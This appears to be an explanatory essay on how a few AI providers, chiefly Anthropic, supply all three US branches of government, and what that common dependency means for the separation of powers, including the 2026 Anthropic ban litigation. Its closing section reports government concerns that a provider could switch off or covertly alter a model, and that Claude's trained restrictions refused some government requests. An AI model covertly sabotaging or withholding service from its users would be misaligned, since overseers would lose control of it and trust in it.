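# One AI provider serving legislatures, executive agencies and courts at once

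## Separated powers, separated persons, and what an AI provider supplies

Under the separation of powers, a legislature makes the law, an executive carries it out, and a judiciary decides disputes about it. Staff in all three branches now use large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply to written instructions. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so one company can end up supplying every branch of the same government.

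In one hypothetical case, a legislator wants water companies to warn households when their drinking water becomes unsafe, and a staffer drafts the bill with an AI model. The legislature passes the bill, which requires "prompt" notice. An executive agency must then write the detailed regulation, and an official there uses the same model to draft one that defines "prompt" as within 24 hours. A water company challenges the regulation in court, arguing that the legislature never authorized so rigid a deadline. The judge's clerk, who has several hundred pages of filings to read, asks the same model to summarize the challenge.

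Nobody in this example has broken a rule. The staffer, the official and the clerk work for different institutions, may never meet, and are each free to discard the model's text. But they all used a model trained by one company, and its text supplied the word "prompt", the 24-hour interpretation of that word, and the judge's first impression of the dispute over it. That company, the provider, develops the model and controls its training, updates and terms of use.

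Whether it matters that one AI provider serves all three branches depends on what separated powers are for, and people use "the separation of powers" for at least three ideals. Separation of functions is the principle that making law, carrying it out and judging disputes under it are distinct tasks that a government should do separately. Separation of persons bars people who staff one branch from also staffing another. Checks and balances are powers that let one branch block, review or correct another, such as a president's veto. A government can have any of these without the others, so anyone who appeals to "the separation of powers" in an argument about AI needs to specify which one they mean.

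### Separation of functions

The usual source for the separation of powers is Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). In Book XI, chapter 6, he defined political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from feeling safe, and held that it requires a government under which nobody need fear anybody else. He argued that combining powers threatens this liberty. A monarch or senate that both makes and executes the laws may make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. If the judge is also the legislator, the subject's life and liberty are exposed to arbitrary control. A judge with executive power might behave "with all the violence of an oppressor". Montesquieu found all three powers combined in the Turkish sultan and in the republics of Italy, where the same magistrates could plunder the state by general decrees and ruin any citizen by an individual judgment.

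These are closer to assertions than to arguments, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complained in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013). They don't explain why officials would be more likely to execute a law tyrannically because they also wrote it. Waldron found a better answer in the English philosopher John Locke, who wrote half a century before Montesquieu. Legislators who must live under their own laws have a reason to write tolerable ones. They lose that reason if they also decide whom to prosecute, because they can then spare themselves the burden. Waldron conceded that the safeguard is imperfect, since a fanatic may accept the burden, and a legislature can word a law so that it falls on a race or sex to which its members do not belong.

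Waldron's own defense of the principle is based on what he called articulated governance, the idea that a government treats people with more respect when it exercises power over them in stages. He gives the example of the writer Voltaire. A nobleman's servants beat Voltaire while their master watched, and Voltaire was sent to the Bastille for complaining. Waldron argued that even if Voltaire had deserved the beating, there should first have been a statute, passed well in advance, then a hearing, and then a formal decision on how and when to carry out the sentence. He counted about ten steps in an ordinary exercise of power. In the water example, legislators debate the duty to warn in general terms and vote on it, the state publishes the law, companies get time to change their procedures, the agency works out a rule and a way to enforce it, and a court hears argument about what the words mean.

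Each stage has its own kind of work, and on Waldron's account the harm comes when the habits of one stage carry over into another. Examples are a legislature passing an act against a named individual instead of deliberating about general rules, and a Soviet judge waiting for a telephone call from someone powerful instead of judging. Agencies that write regulations are an awkward case because they belong to the executive but make something very like law. Waldron could accept this if the rule-making stays distinct from enforcement and adjudication, both in conception and, as far as possible, in its institutions.

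Waldron also considered whether one person could keep the functions apart in thought alone. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges in the Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without a jury. They would give themselves the formal directions that a jury would have received, make separate findings of fact, and only then pass sentence. Waldron saw value in this discipline but thought it far too weak to rely on. He concluded that the constitutional tradition had been wise to insist on separate institutions, offices and personnel as well. The Diplock judge is a useful comparison for a single model that works under three sets of instructions.

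### Separation of persons

The political scientist M. J. C. Vile (1998) gives the clearest statement of the demand for separate personnel in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, a chapter of a longer history of the idea. Vile set out a "pure doctrine" as a benchmark, while granting that hardly anyone had held it in full or put it into practice. It has four elements: government consists of three agencies; each agency keeps to its own function; no individual belongs to more than one agency at a time; and each agency, simply by existing separately, checks the others. Vile regarded the rule about individuals as the most dramatic of the four. It prevents one group from staffing all the agencies and so controlling the whole machinery of the state, which could happen even if each agency kept to its own function.

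Vile thought separate agencies would still have some value if their memberships overlapped. Different procedures, professional training, colleagues and traditions give each agency an interest of its own, and that interest can restrain even people who belong to two agencies. Waldron's list of principles has no separate entry for persons, but under a broader principle, the division of power, he warns against too much power in the hands of "any one person, group, or agency", whatever offices they hold.

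Virginia wrote the personal rule into its revolutionary constitution. The clause, which James Madison quoted in *The Federalist 47* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, barred anyone from exercising the powers of more than one department at the same time, except that county court justices could sit in the legislature. The federal constitution's Incompatibility Clause is narrower, barring anyone who holds an office under the United States from being a member of Congress. In *Article I, Section 6*, the law professors Steven Calabresi and Jay Wexler credit the clause with keeping the United States from developing parliamentary government, because powerful members of Congress cannot demand seats in the cabinet.

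That was a side effect. British monarchs had bought votes in the House of Commons with lucrative offices, and the framers wanted to prevent the same practice in America. The Heritage Foundation's *The Incompatibility Clause* likewise describes the purpose as preventing presidents from unduly influencing members through appointments, more than protecting the separation of branches. The framers feared that shared personnel would make a legislator's judgment depend on somebody else's favor. The clause does not stop a judge from holding executive office, however, and Calabresi and Wexler list several who did. John Marshall was both Secretary of State and Chief Justice in February 1801, and Chief Justice Earl Warren led the executive commission on the assassination of President Kennedy.

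Parliamentary systems allow the same people to hold legislative and executive office. Montesquieu had warned that liberty would end if the executive consisted of people chosen from the legislature, but Britain later adopted roughly that arrangement. Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution*, identified the system's "efficient secret" as the nearly complete fusion of executive and legislative powers, with the cabinet as the link. Law Wales' *The three branches of government* explains that the prime minister and most other ministers sit in the House of Commons, while judges may not stand for election to Parliament. Vile calls such an arrangement a partial separation of persons.

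Britain has moved further toward separating judges from the other branches. Until 2005 the Lord Chancellor headed the judiciary, sat in the cabinet and presided over the House of Lords. The Constitutional Reform Act of that year ended the office's judicial role and set up a Supreme Court outside the House of Lords. Eleven of the twelve serving Law Lords became its first justices in 2009, and according to the UK Parliament they lost the right to sit or vote in the Lords until they retire from the court. Britain still allows ministers to sit in the legislature. The US constitution forbids that, but it does not stop judges from taking executive posts.

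### Checks and balances

Vile noted that the pure doctrine offers no means of restraining a branch that ignores its limits, because any active restraint would count as interference in another branch's function. Constitution-makers addressed this by giving each branch a limited part in the work of the others, such as an executive veto over legislation or a legislative power to impeach. Montesquieu had already wanted the executive to be able to reject laws and each legislative chamber to be able to reject the other's.

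A veto breaches a strict separation of functions, and opponents of the US constitution objected to this kind of mixing. Madison replied that they had misread Montesquieu. He argued that the danger lay in the same people exercising the whole power of two branches, and that a partial share in another branch's acts was harmless. He noted that England's king could veto laws and appoint judges, and that no American state had kept its branches entirely apart.

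In the next essay, *The Federalist 48*, Madison went further and argued that separation cannot last without some mixing, since each branch needs a constitutional means of controlling the others. He called written limits alone "parchment barriers". His evidence was Virginia, the state with the rule against holding two kinds of power at once. He quoted its former governor, Thomas Jefferson, who reported that the legislature habitually decided disputes that belonged in court and directed the executive. Members of the other branches did not resist because they depended on the legislature for their pay and, in some cases, for keeping their posts. Pennsylvania's official reviewers found that the legislature there had varied judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed, and had taken over judicial cases. In both states the offices remained formally separate, but dependence on the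 legislature undermined the separation. Madison took it as evident that no branch should have, "directly or indirectly, an overruling influence" over the others, and he concluded from the two states that written limits are not enough to prevent such influence.

*The Federalist 51*, probably written by Madison though Alexander Hamilton also claimed it, sets out how to keep the departments of government separate. Each should have "a will of its own". Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should depend on them as little as possible for pay. They also need the legal means and personal motives to resist encroachment by the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Madison worried more about continuing dependence than about who made an appointment. He let other branches appoint judges because tenure for life soon destroys any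 sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

All of this concerns one branch's hold over another. Madison did not discuss a supplier outside government on which every branch relies, and the texts don't settle whether such a supplier breaches the separation of persons. Waldron and Vile do recognize influence that runs outside formal offices. Waldron, citing the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, accepted that party loyalty between legislators and executive officials can undermine a separation even when different people hold the powers. Vile insisted that any modern version of the theory must account for parties and interest groups.

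### What the provider controls and what the customer controls

A provider's potential influence depends on what it still controls after the sale. The core of the product is the trained model, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text the model produces in response to a user's text. The provider sets these numbers by training the model, first to predict text from an enormous collection and then on examples and ratings of better and worse answers. Buyers rarely learn in detail what went into either stage, and most never hold a copy of the model.

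Training also gives the model its built-in rules of conduct. The provider decides which requests the model should refuse, how it should treat contested political questions, and whose instructions should prevail when the provider's and the customer's conflict. Users can see some of these choices, as when a model declines a request. Others show up only as tendencies, such as favoring precise deadlines over loose standards, and a user who sees one answer at a time is unlikely to notice them.

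Providers often replace their models and retire old versions. A customer can sometimes stay on a particular version for a while, but the provider decides for how long. The provider, or a cloud company that works with it, usually runs the model too, so the clerk's question and the attached filings go to a data center and the answer comes back from there. The terms of use state what customers may do with the model, what the provider may do with the text it receives, and when the provider may suspend the service. A large government buyer can negotiate these terms, but it still needs the provider to carry them out.

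Open-weight models divide control differently. Their developers publish the parameters, so a government can download them and run the model on its own machines. The government then controls hosting and the timing of updates, but the model still reflects the developer's training choices.

Many officials do not deal directly with an AI provider. They use a legal research service, drafting tool or office program from a product vendor, a company that sells a tool built on another company's model. The vendor chooses the model, adds its own standing instructions and may switch models later. A legislature and a court could therefore buy from unrelated vendors and still rely on the same model. When two or more branches rely on one model or provider, whether directly or through a product, they have a common dependency.

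The staffer, the official and the clerk each have considerable control over the output, because they write their own instructions and choose which documents to supply. A clerk who asks for the strongest argument on each side, with page references, will get a different document from one who asks for a short summary. The conversations are normally separate, so when the model summarizes the challenge, it has no record of having helped to draft the bill. But all three conversations use the same model parameters, and so share whatever tendencies training produced.

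The customer also decides whether to accept the output. A model's draft has no legal force until a legislature enacts it, an agency issues it or a judge signs it. How good that decision is depends on how well the customer checks the draft. The clerk can compare every sentence of the summary with the filings and strike out errors. An omitted argument is much harder to catch, because the clerk would have to read the several hundred pages to find it.

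## How the same models reached legislatures, agencies and courts

The staffer, the official and the clerk in the water example all had access to the same model. In August 2025 the US government moved toward giving their federal counterparts a shared model too. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, agreed with the AI company Anthropic to offer Anthropic's model, Claude, to all three branches for $1.

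An offer doesn't prove that anyone used the model. Congress and the courts each decide which software their staff may use for official work, and staff might ignore an approved tool or use an unapproved one. Public records cover offers well, approvals less consistently and daily use poorly.

### The $1 agreements

The agreement covered Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government for up to a year. The government version meets FedRAMP High, the strictest federal security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. GSA announced a price of $1 per agency and said Anthropic would provide technical help and keep the models up to date.

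Executive agencies could order Claude immediately through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with pre-negotiated prices. Members of Congress and the judiciary could get it only "pending their approval", and their institutions had to buy it through their own contracts, on the terms GSA had obtained. GSA is part of the executive, so one branch negotiated the price for all three, but Congress and the courts still decided whether to buy.

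Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a sales sheet from the reseller that handled the orders, limited the $1 price to Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller model families. The offer excluded Opus, the company's most capable line when the deal began, although GSA had advertised "the most advanced American AI models". A court that accepted the offer would have had weaker models than a customer paying full price.

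Carahsoft gave the expiry date as August 10, 2026. A month later, Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, gave the price as $1 per user and reported that GSA had moved the expiry from the end of September to October 31. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*, had reported in mid-August that GSA had already agreed to extend some of its discounts. An earlier extension may therefore explain the different dates, but it would not explain why one source priced the deal per organization and another per user.

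In late October GSA and Anthropic replaced the flat fee with a 40% discount on whatever an agency uses, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). State, local, tribal and territorial governments can also get the discount, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). That announcement does not mention Congress or the federal courts, so it is unclear whether the terms covering all three branches stayed in effect after the $1 price ended.

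OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached a $1 agreement with GSA a few days before Anthropic did, but only executive agencies could use it. The agreement that replaced it halves the price of usage until the end of 2028 and is open to state, local and tribal governments (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Google priced its Gemini models at $0.47 per agency for a year, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported a further extension in November 2026.

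Introductory prices like these are one way dependence begins. For a year the tool costs almost nothing, so staff learn to use it and offices arrange their work around it. Then the agency starts paying for every request. Wilkinson described agencies as already dealing with their dependence on promotional pricing, and cited a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that usage-based bills are hard to predict.

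### Congress

In 2024 the House of Representatives banned its staff from using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson's office announced that the House would adopt it. According to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025), the chamber was also evaluating the business versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

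The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that the House had cleared all four for official work by August 2026. The House had bought 6,000 Copilot licenses, and about half were in use. Copilot suited the House because it already ran on Microsoft software, and officials thought keeping congressional work in one system was safer.

In March 2026, the office of the Senate's chief information officer approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot for use "with Senate data", according to a notice reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. Every Senate employee could use Copilot immediately and get a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The office recommended Copilot for drafting and editing documents, summarizing information and preparing briefing material. Since 2023, the Senate had allowed chatbots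 only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.

Claude, the one model that GSA had offered to all three branches, was not among the three the Senate had approved. Aides from different offices may therefore have different tools, as a trainer from POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that teaches congressional staff to use AI, pointed out in remarks published by AEI, a Washington think tank. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices had chatbots but no authorization for more advanced AI tools. FedScoop asked the Senate office in charge how the Senate was buying its licenses but got no answer, and it could not establish whether the discounts for agencies extended to Congress.

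It is harder to find out how staff use the tools. The Washington Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. One Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write their questions. Someone in Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office pasted a reply from Claude, including the time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the annual defense bill. Luna was unembarrassed and responded that most staff use AI.

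None of this broke House rules. Under current guidance, AI may help write a bill but not finalize it, and staff may not give a chatbot sensitive material such as constituents' information. Most of the staffers the Post interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody it asked could recall either chamber formally disciplining anyone for breaking them. Wilson (2026) of POPVOX Foundation told House appropriators in March that staff in every training session felt behind and unsure of what the House permits (*Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

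Spending records give a rough idea of which AI tools House offices choose for themselves. POPVOX, a civic technology company, searched House disbursements from January 2025 to March 2026 and found about $157,000 of spending on identifiable AI tools. OpenAI received 72% of it and Anthropic about 9%. Anthropic's share was some $13,400 in 38 payments, an average of about $350 each, so these offices were mostly not buying Claude for $1.

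The sums are small and the records are far from complete. Copilot, which the House bought centrally, does not appear in them, and neither do free accounts. The same search found no AI tools in the Senate's records, but POPVOX attributed this to the limits of the data and did not conclude that the Senate wasn't using them. Still, spending in the first three months of 2026 was 3.5 times what it had been a year earlier, and ChatGPT accounted for most of the growth.

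People familiar with House operations told the Post that one reason for the hurry is that Congress cannot oversee the executive effectively if it falls behind the executive's way of working. This is a fair argument from checks and balances, but following it also pushes Congress toward the same few suppliers that the agencies use.

State legislatures may rely on AI more heavily because they have fewer staff. In South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse told the Post she has used AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing legislation. Many state legislatures have no rules on AI use.

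### Executive agencies

Much of what the public knows about federal agencies' use of Claude came out in early 2026, when President Trump directed them to stop using Anthropic's products and reporters asked which uses would have to end. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had disclosed for 2025. Roughly half of the lists mentioned Claude or Anthropic.

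That is almost certainly an undercount, because the lists leave out the Defense Department, national security uses and most research, and agencies differ in how much detail they give. The Treasury did not mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. The Department of Health and Human Services had accepted the $1 offer, but FedScoop could not determine how many other agencies had.

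Agencies have kept using Claude since. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that about 500 federal, state and local government organizations were using it, and that usage in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. The company did not say how it measured usage, and growth from a low base can look dramatic. OpenAI's figure, which Will reported in September, is over a million government employees, but it counts people with access.

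How agencies use the models matters for the separation of powers, and most of the documented uses of Claude have little to do with making rules. NASA was testing a chatbot that edits documents and explains code. The International Trade Administration wanted to automate reports for policy analysis. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment policy for the civil service, came closest to rulemaking. Its disclosure lists "summarization, drafting, and decision support", but the project was still in a test phase and the entry doesn't specify what staff were drafting.

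The evidence of AI in regulation is stronger for another provider, Google. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Both chambers of Congress have since cleared Gemini for official work. Congressional staff and department officials could therefore already use the same company's models to draft a transport bill and the regulations that implement it.

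### Federal judges

The evidence on judges is better because it comes from a random sample. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues selected 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, keeping the four types in proportion. They emailed a questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges answered.

About 62% of those judges had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They preferred tools made for lawyers. The most widely used were the AI features of Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, at 38.4%. ChatGPT followed at 28.6%, then CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters product, at about 21%. One judge (0.9%) had used Claude, and did so rarely.

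Judges mostly used AI to find and read material. Thirty percent used it for legal research and 15.5% to review documents. 1.8% had used it to draft orders, opinions or other case filings, and 4.5% to inform decisions. Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff, with about 40% saying someone in chambers used AI for legal research. One in five judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy.

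These numbers warrant caution. More than three-quarters of the judges did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it. Even if they were typical, the margin of error would still be about nine percentage points either way. Only six appeals judges answered, and the survey excluded the Supreme Court and all state courts. Judges also had to answer on behalf of their clerks, and some admitted they didn't know what their clerks were doing.

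Some judges may not have counted their own AI use, either. Fifteen who reported using at least one of the listed tools also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Jaitley and colleagues deliberately left AI undefined, and a judge who runs a Westlaw search may not think of it as using AI.

A more important limit here is that the researchers asked about products, and a product's name often doesn't show whose model it uses. The figure for Claude therefore covers only judges who knowingly used Anthropic's own product.

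### The layers beneath a product's name

An AI tool has several layers, and a different company may supply each one. The top layer is the product that the vendor sells. Below it there is often agent software, which lets a model work through a task in several steps. The lower layers are the model and the cloud service that runs it.

In March 2026, *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes* (Ashraf and Colbert, 2026) announced that Thomson Reuters had rebuilt CoCounsel around Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. Suppose the judge in the water case asks the new version whether "prompt" can mean 24 hours. In a system of this kind, the agent software sends the question to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, perhaps for a search of earlier cases on the word. The software runs the search in Westlaw and returns the results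 to the model, which may request another search or the full text of a decision. This continues until the model produces an answer with citations.

Thomson Reuters supplies the cases, the instructions and the screen where the judge reads the answer. Anthropic supplies the agent software and, for at least part of the work, the model that determines what to search for and how to describe the results. Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, called Claude the "foundation layer" of the system.

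Jaitley and colleagues had finished their survey three months before this announcement. About a fifth of the judges they surveyed used CoCounsel, and one used Claude. If the CoCounsel users move to the rebuilt version, which Thomson Reuters planned to release generally later in 2026, the share of judges who rely on Claude in some form could rise from under 1% to about 20%. This could happen without any judge choosing Claude or any court accepting GSA's offer.

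Suppose the official who drafted the water regulation uses Copilot. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Microsoft, which has long used OpenAI's models in Copilot, has also integrated Claude. Another agency might have a tool like StateChat, the State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of employees use for drafting, summaries and translation. StateChat runs on software from the data company Palantir and draws on several models. Claude was one of them until the 2026 directive, according to FedScoop.

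In its disclosed entry for a cybersecurity tool, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed Andesite AI as the vendor, Amazon's Bedrock as the cloud service and Claude Sonnet as the model. Someone who saw only the vendor's name would not know that Anthropic was involved.

The House aide may open Claude directly, in which case Anthropic supplies both the product and the model. The judge, the official and the aide may therefore use differently named products from different companies and all receive text from Claude.

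A product can route its work among several models. It might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a more capable one, or switch suppliers when a service fails. Thomson Reuters calls its architecture "model-agnostic" and is also developing its own language model. Two CoCounsel users could therefore get answers from different models, as could a Senate aide and an agency lawyer who both use Copilot. Only the vendor's record of a request would show which model wrote a particular passage.

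Goodwin and Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, go further and describe Claude as "a common technical substrate" beneath systems the government already depends on, naming Palantir, Copilot and Bedrock. Their evidence shows that Claude is available in all three, but not how much government work it does there. Government editions of a product also don't always include the same models as the commercial editions. Still, their argument explains why counting only contracts with Anthropic would understate the government's dependence on Claude.

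They add that developers write software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and that nobody can reliably identify the resulting code afterwards. An agency that doesn't run Claude could therefore still depend on a program Claude helped write. This dependence is weaker because Anthropic doesn't control the finished program.

### How complete the common dependency is

Official documents show a similar pattern in Britain, where Microsoft supplied both the executive and the courts. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 on a three-month trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Copilot. In guidance issued the same year, the judiciary of England and Wales told judges that Copilot Chat was available on their own devices. These documents don't cover Parliament.

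In the United States, the evidence covers all three branches of government. The table shows both the approvals that The Washington Post reported and the results of the survey by Jaitley and colleagues.

| Product | Executive agencies | House | Senate | Federal judges who had used it at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Half-price usage through 2028 | Cleared | Cleared | 28.6% |
| Copilot | In wide use | Cleared | Cleared | 15.2% |
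| Gemini | $0.47 per agency, extended in November 2026 | Cleared | Cleared | 15.2% |
| Claude | 40% discount since October 2026 | Cleared | Not cleared | 0.9% |

Anthropic's agreement named all three branches, but OpenAI's presence in them is better documented. Both chambers of Congress have approved ChatGPT, House offices spend more on it than on all other identifiable AI tools combined, and more than a quarter of the surveyed judges had tried it. OpenAI's original $1 deal did not cover Congress or the courts, so it explains little of the company's position there. Claude's direct presence is much smaller, though CoCounsel and Copilot may add to it in ways that no approval list would record.

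Staff in every branch already use models from the same few providers, so in that sense the branches share a dependency. The courts use AI least. Five of the 112 judges used ChatGPT weekly, none used it daily, and hardly any drafted opinions with AI. Congress and the agencies use AI more, but nobody has published a count of how many bills or regulations contain AI-generated text. None of this evidence follows a single law through all three branches with the same model used in each, as in the water example. But nothing in the approvals reported so far would prevent that from happening, at least with ChatGPT.

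## What happens to the branches when a provider is cut off

If the staffer, the official and the clerk in the water example all work with one model, anything that stops the model interrupts the work of all three. The provider therefore has power over several branches, because it can refuse certain uses or withdraw the service. Any branch that has power over the provider gains the same power over the other branches. For example, a president who can make a company shut down a model can take that model away from judges without having authority over the courts.

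The effect of such an order depends on who receives it. If the president tells executive agencies to stop using a model, Congress and the courts can keep using it, but if the executive makes the provider take the model down, they lose it too. The US government took both kinds of action against Anthropic in 2026.

### The limits Anthropic would not lift

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would select and strike targets on its own. In the fall of 2025 the department, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's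 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet do either job safely. The company also believed that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of the whole government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since invoking the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

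Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and the Justice Department told the court in March that the company's terms had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch", as Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026) reported. The complaint has some force. Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and that Hegseth's department was free to use another provider. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

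Congress had no part in this negotiation, although limits on domestic surveillance are normally a matter for legislation. Anthropic's terms of use partly substituted for a statute but were a less secure safeguard. They bound only Anthropic's customers, and Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who had never raised the issue.

### The ban

On the afternoon of February 27, shortly before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon got six months to stop because Claude was already part of its military platforms. In his own post, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. The government had never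 applied that label to an American company. Formal letters followed in early March, under two different statutes.

Agencies reacted at different speeds. GSA suspended Claude the same day on USAi, the AI platform it provides to other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Veterans Affairs only suspended access pending further guidance, and some of the agencies that Anthropic later sued had done nothing. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The order to stop using Claude apparently came before the department had found out what relied on it.

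The best-documented effect of the ban is at the State Department, which moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Diplomats kept their chatbot because the department had a second supplier. But according to TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’*, the replacement's information ended in May 2024, which made it almost two years out of date.

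The order also affected companies that sell to the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know which rules applied to products that already contained work done with Claude.

None of this bound Congress or the courts. The Senate nevertheless left Claude off its approved list in March, and nobody has publicly explained why. Its officials may not have finished vetting Claude. But if they avoided Claude because the president had attacked its provider, an order addressed to the executive branch changed what a legislature uses. The House cleared Claude, which suggests that a chamber could ignore the dispute.

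The ban could also have reached the other branches through purchasing. GSA, which had negotiated the terms on which Congress and the courts could buy Claude, removed Anthropic's products from its catalogue of contracts. It is unclear whether Congress and the courts could still have bought Claude on those terms in March.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on March 9. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in the federal trial court for northern California, blocked the ban and the designation on March 26. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she accepted that the Defense Department may choose its own AI products and stop using Claude whenever it likes, but found that it probably could not punish Anthropic for criticizing the government in the press. The accompanying *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) therefore barred the agencies from carrying out the president's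 directive but did not require anyone to use Claude. On April 3, five weeks after the ban, GSA announced that it was restoring Anthropic's products to its catalogue (Lyskawa, 2026, *GSA Restores Anthropic Technology Post-Injunction*).

Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, on April 7. A week later, *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (Rajan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the Commerce Department's AI center was testing the model's hacking ability. "Skirt" overstates it, since Commerce was a defendant in Lin's case and the injunction had already suspended the ban there. The same report says that staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings from Anthropic about Mythos, so Congress was still dealing with the company despite the president's dispute with it.

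Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in her final judgment on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond the statute he cited, which requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth had sent the committees six identical letters that discussed neither. The court therefore enforced a safeguard that Congress had written for its own benefit but had not tried to enforce itself.

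But Lin rejected the one claim Anthropic had framed in terms of the separation of powers. The company argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the president to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic's passing references to procurement laws and to Congress's power over spending did not prove this. The ban failed because of how the government had treated Anthropic. The ban's possible effects on the other branches played no part in the ruling, and a similar ban might survive in court if the president gave proper notice and did not mention the company's opinions.

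The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered Anthropic's challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. She had already criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

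The statute before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court concerns manipulation by "any person". The judges also disagreed about how much the government should worry about a provider that has said no.

In March the government warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It later abandoned that argument, and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The two contested limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government then argued that Anthropic could hide something harmful in the next version. Fortune (2026) reported that at a July hearing the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them. Lin replied in effect that this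 is true of every provider's models, so it was no reason to single out Anthropic.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same opacity. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company had also been in a dispute over whether its terms allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority thought this left the department reasonably unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On speech, they held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

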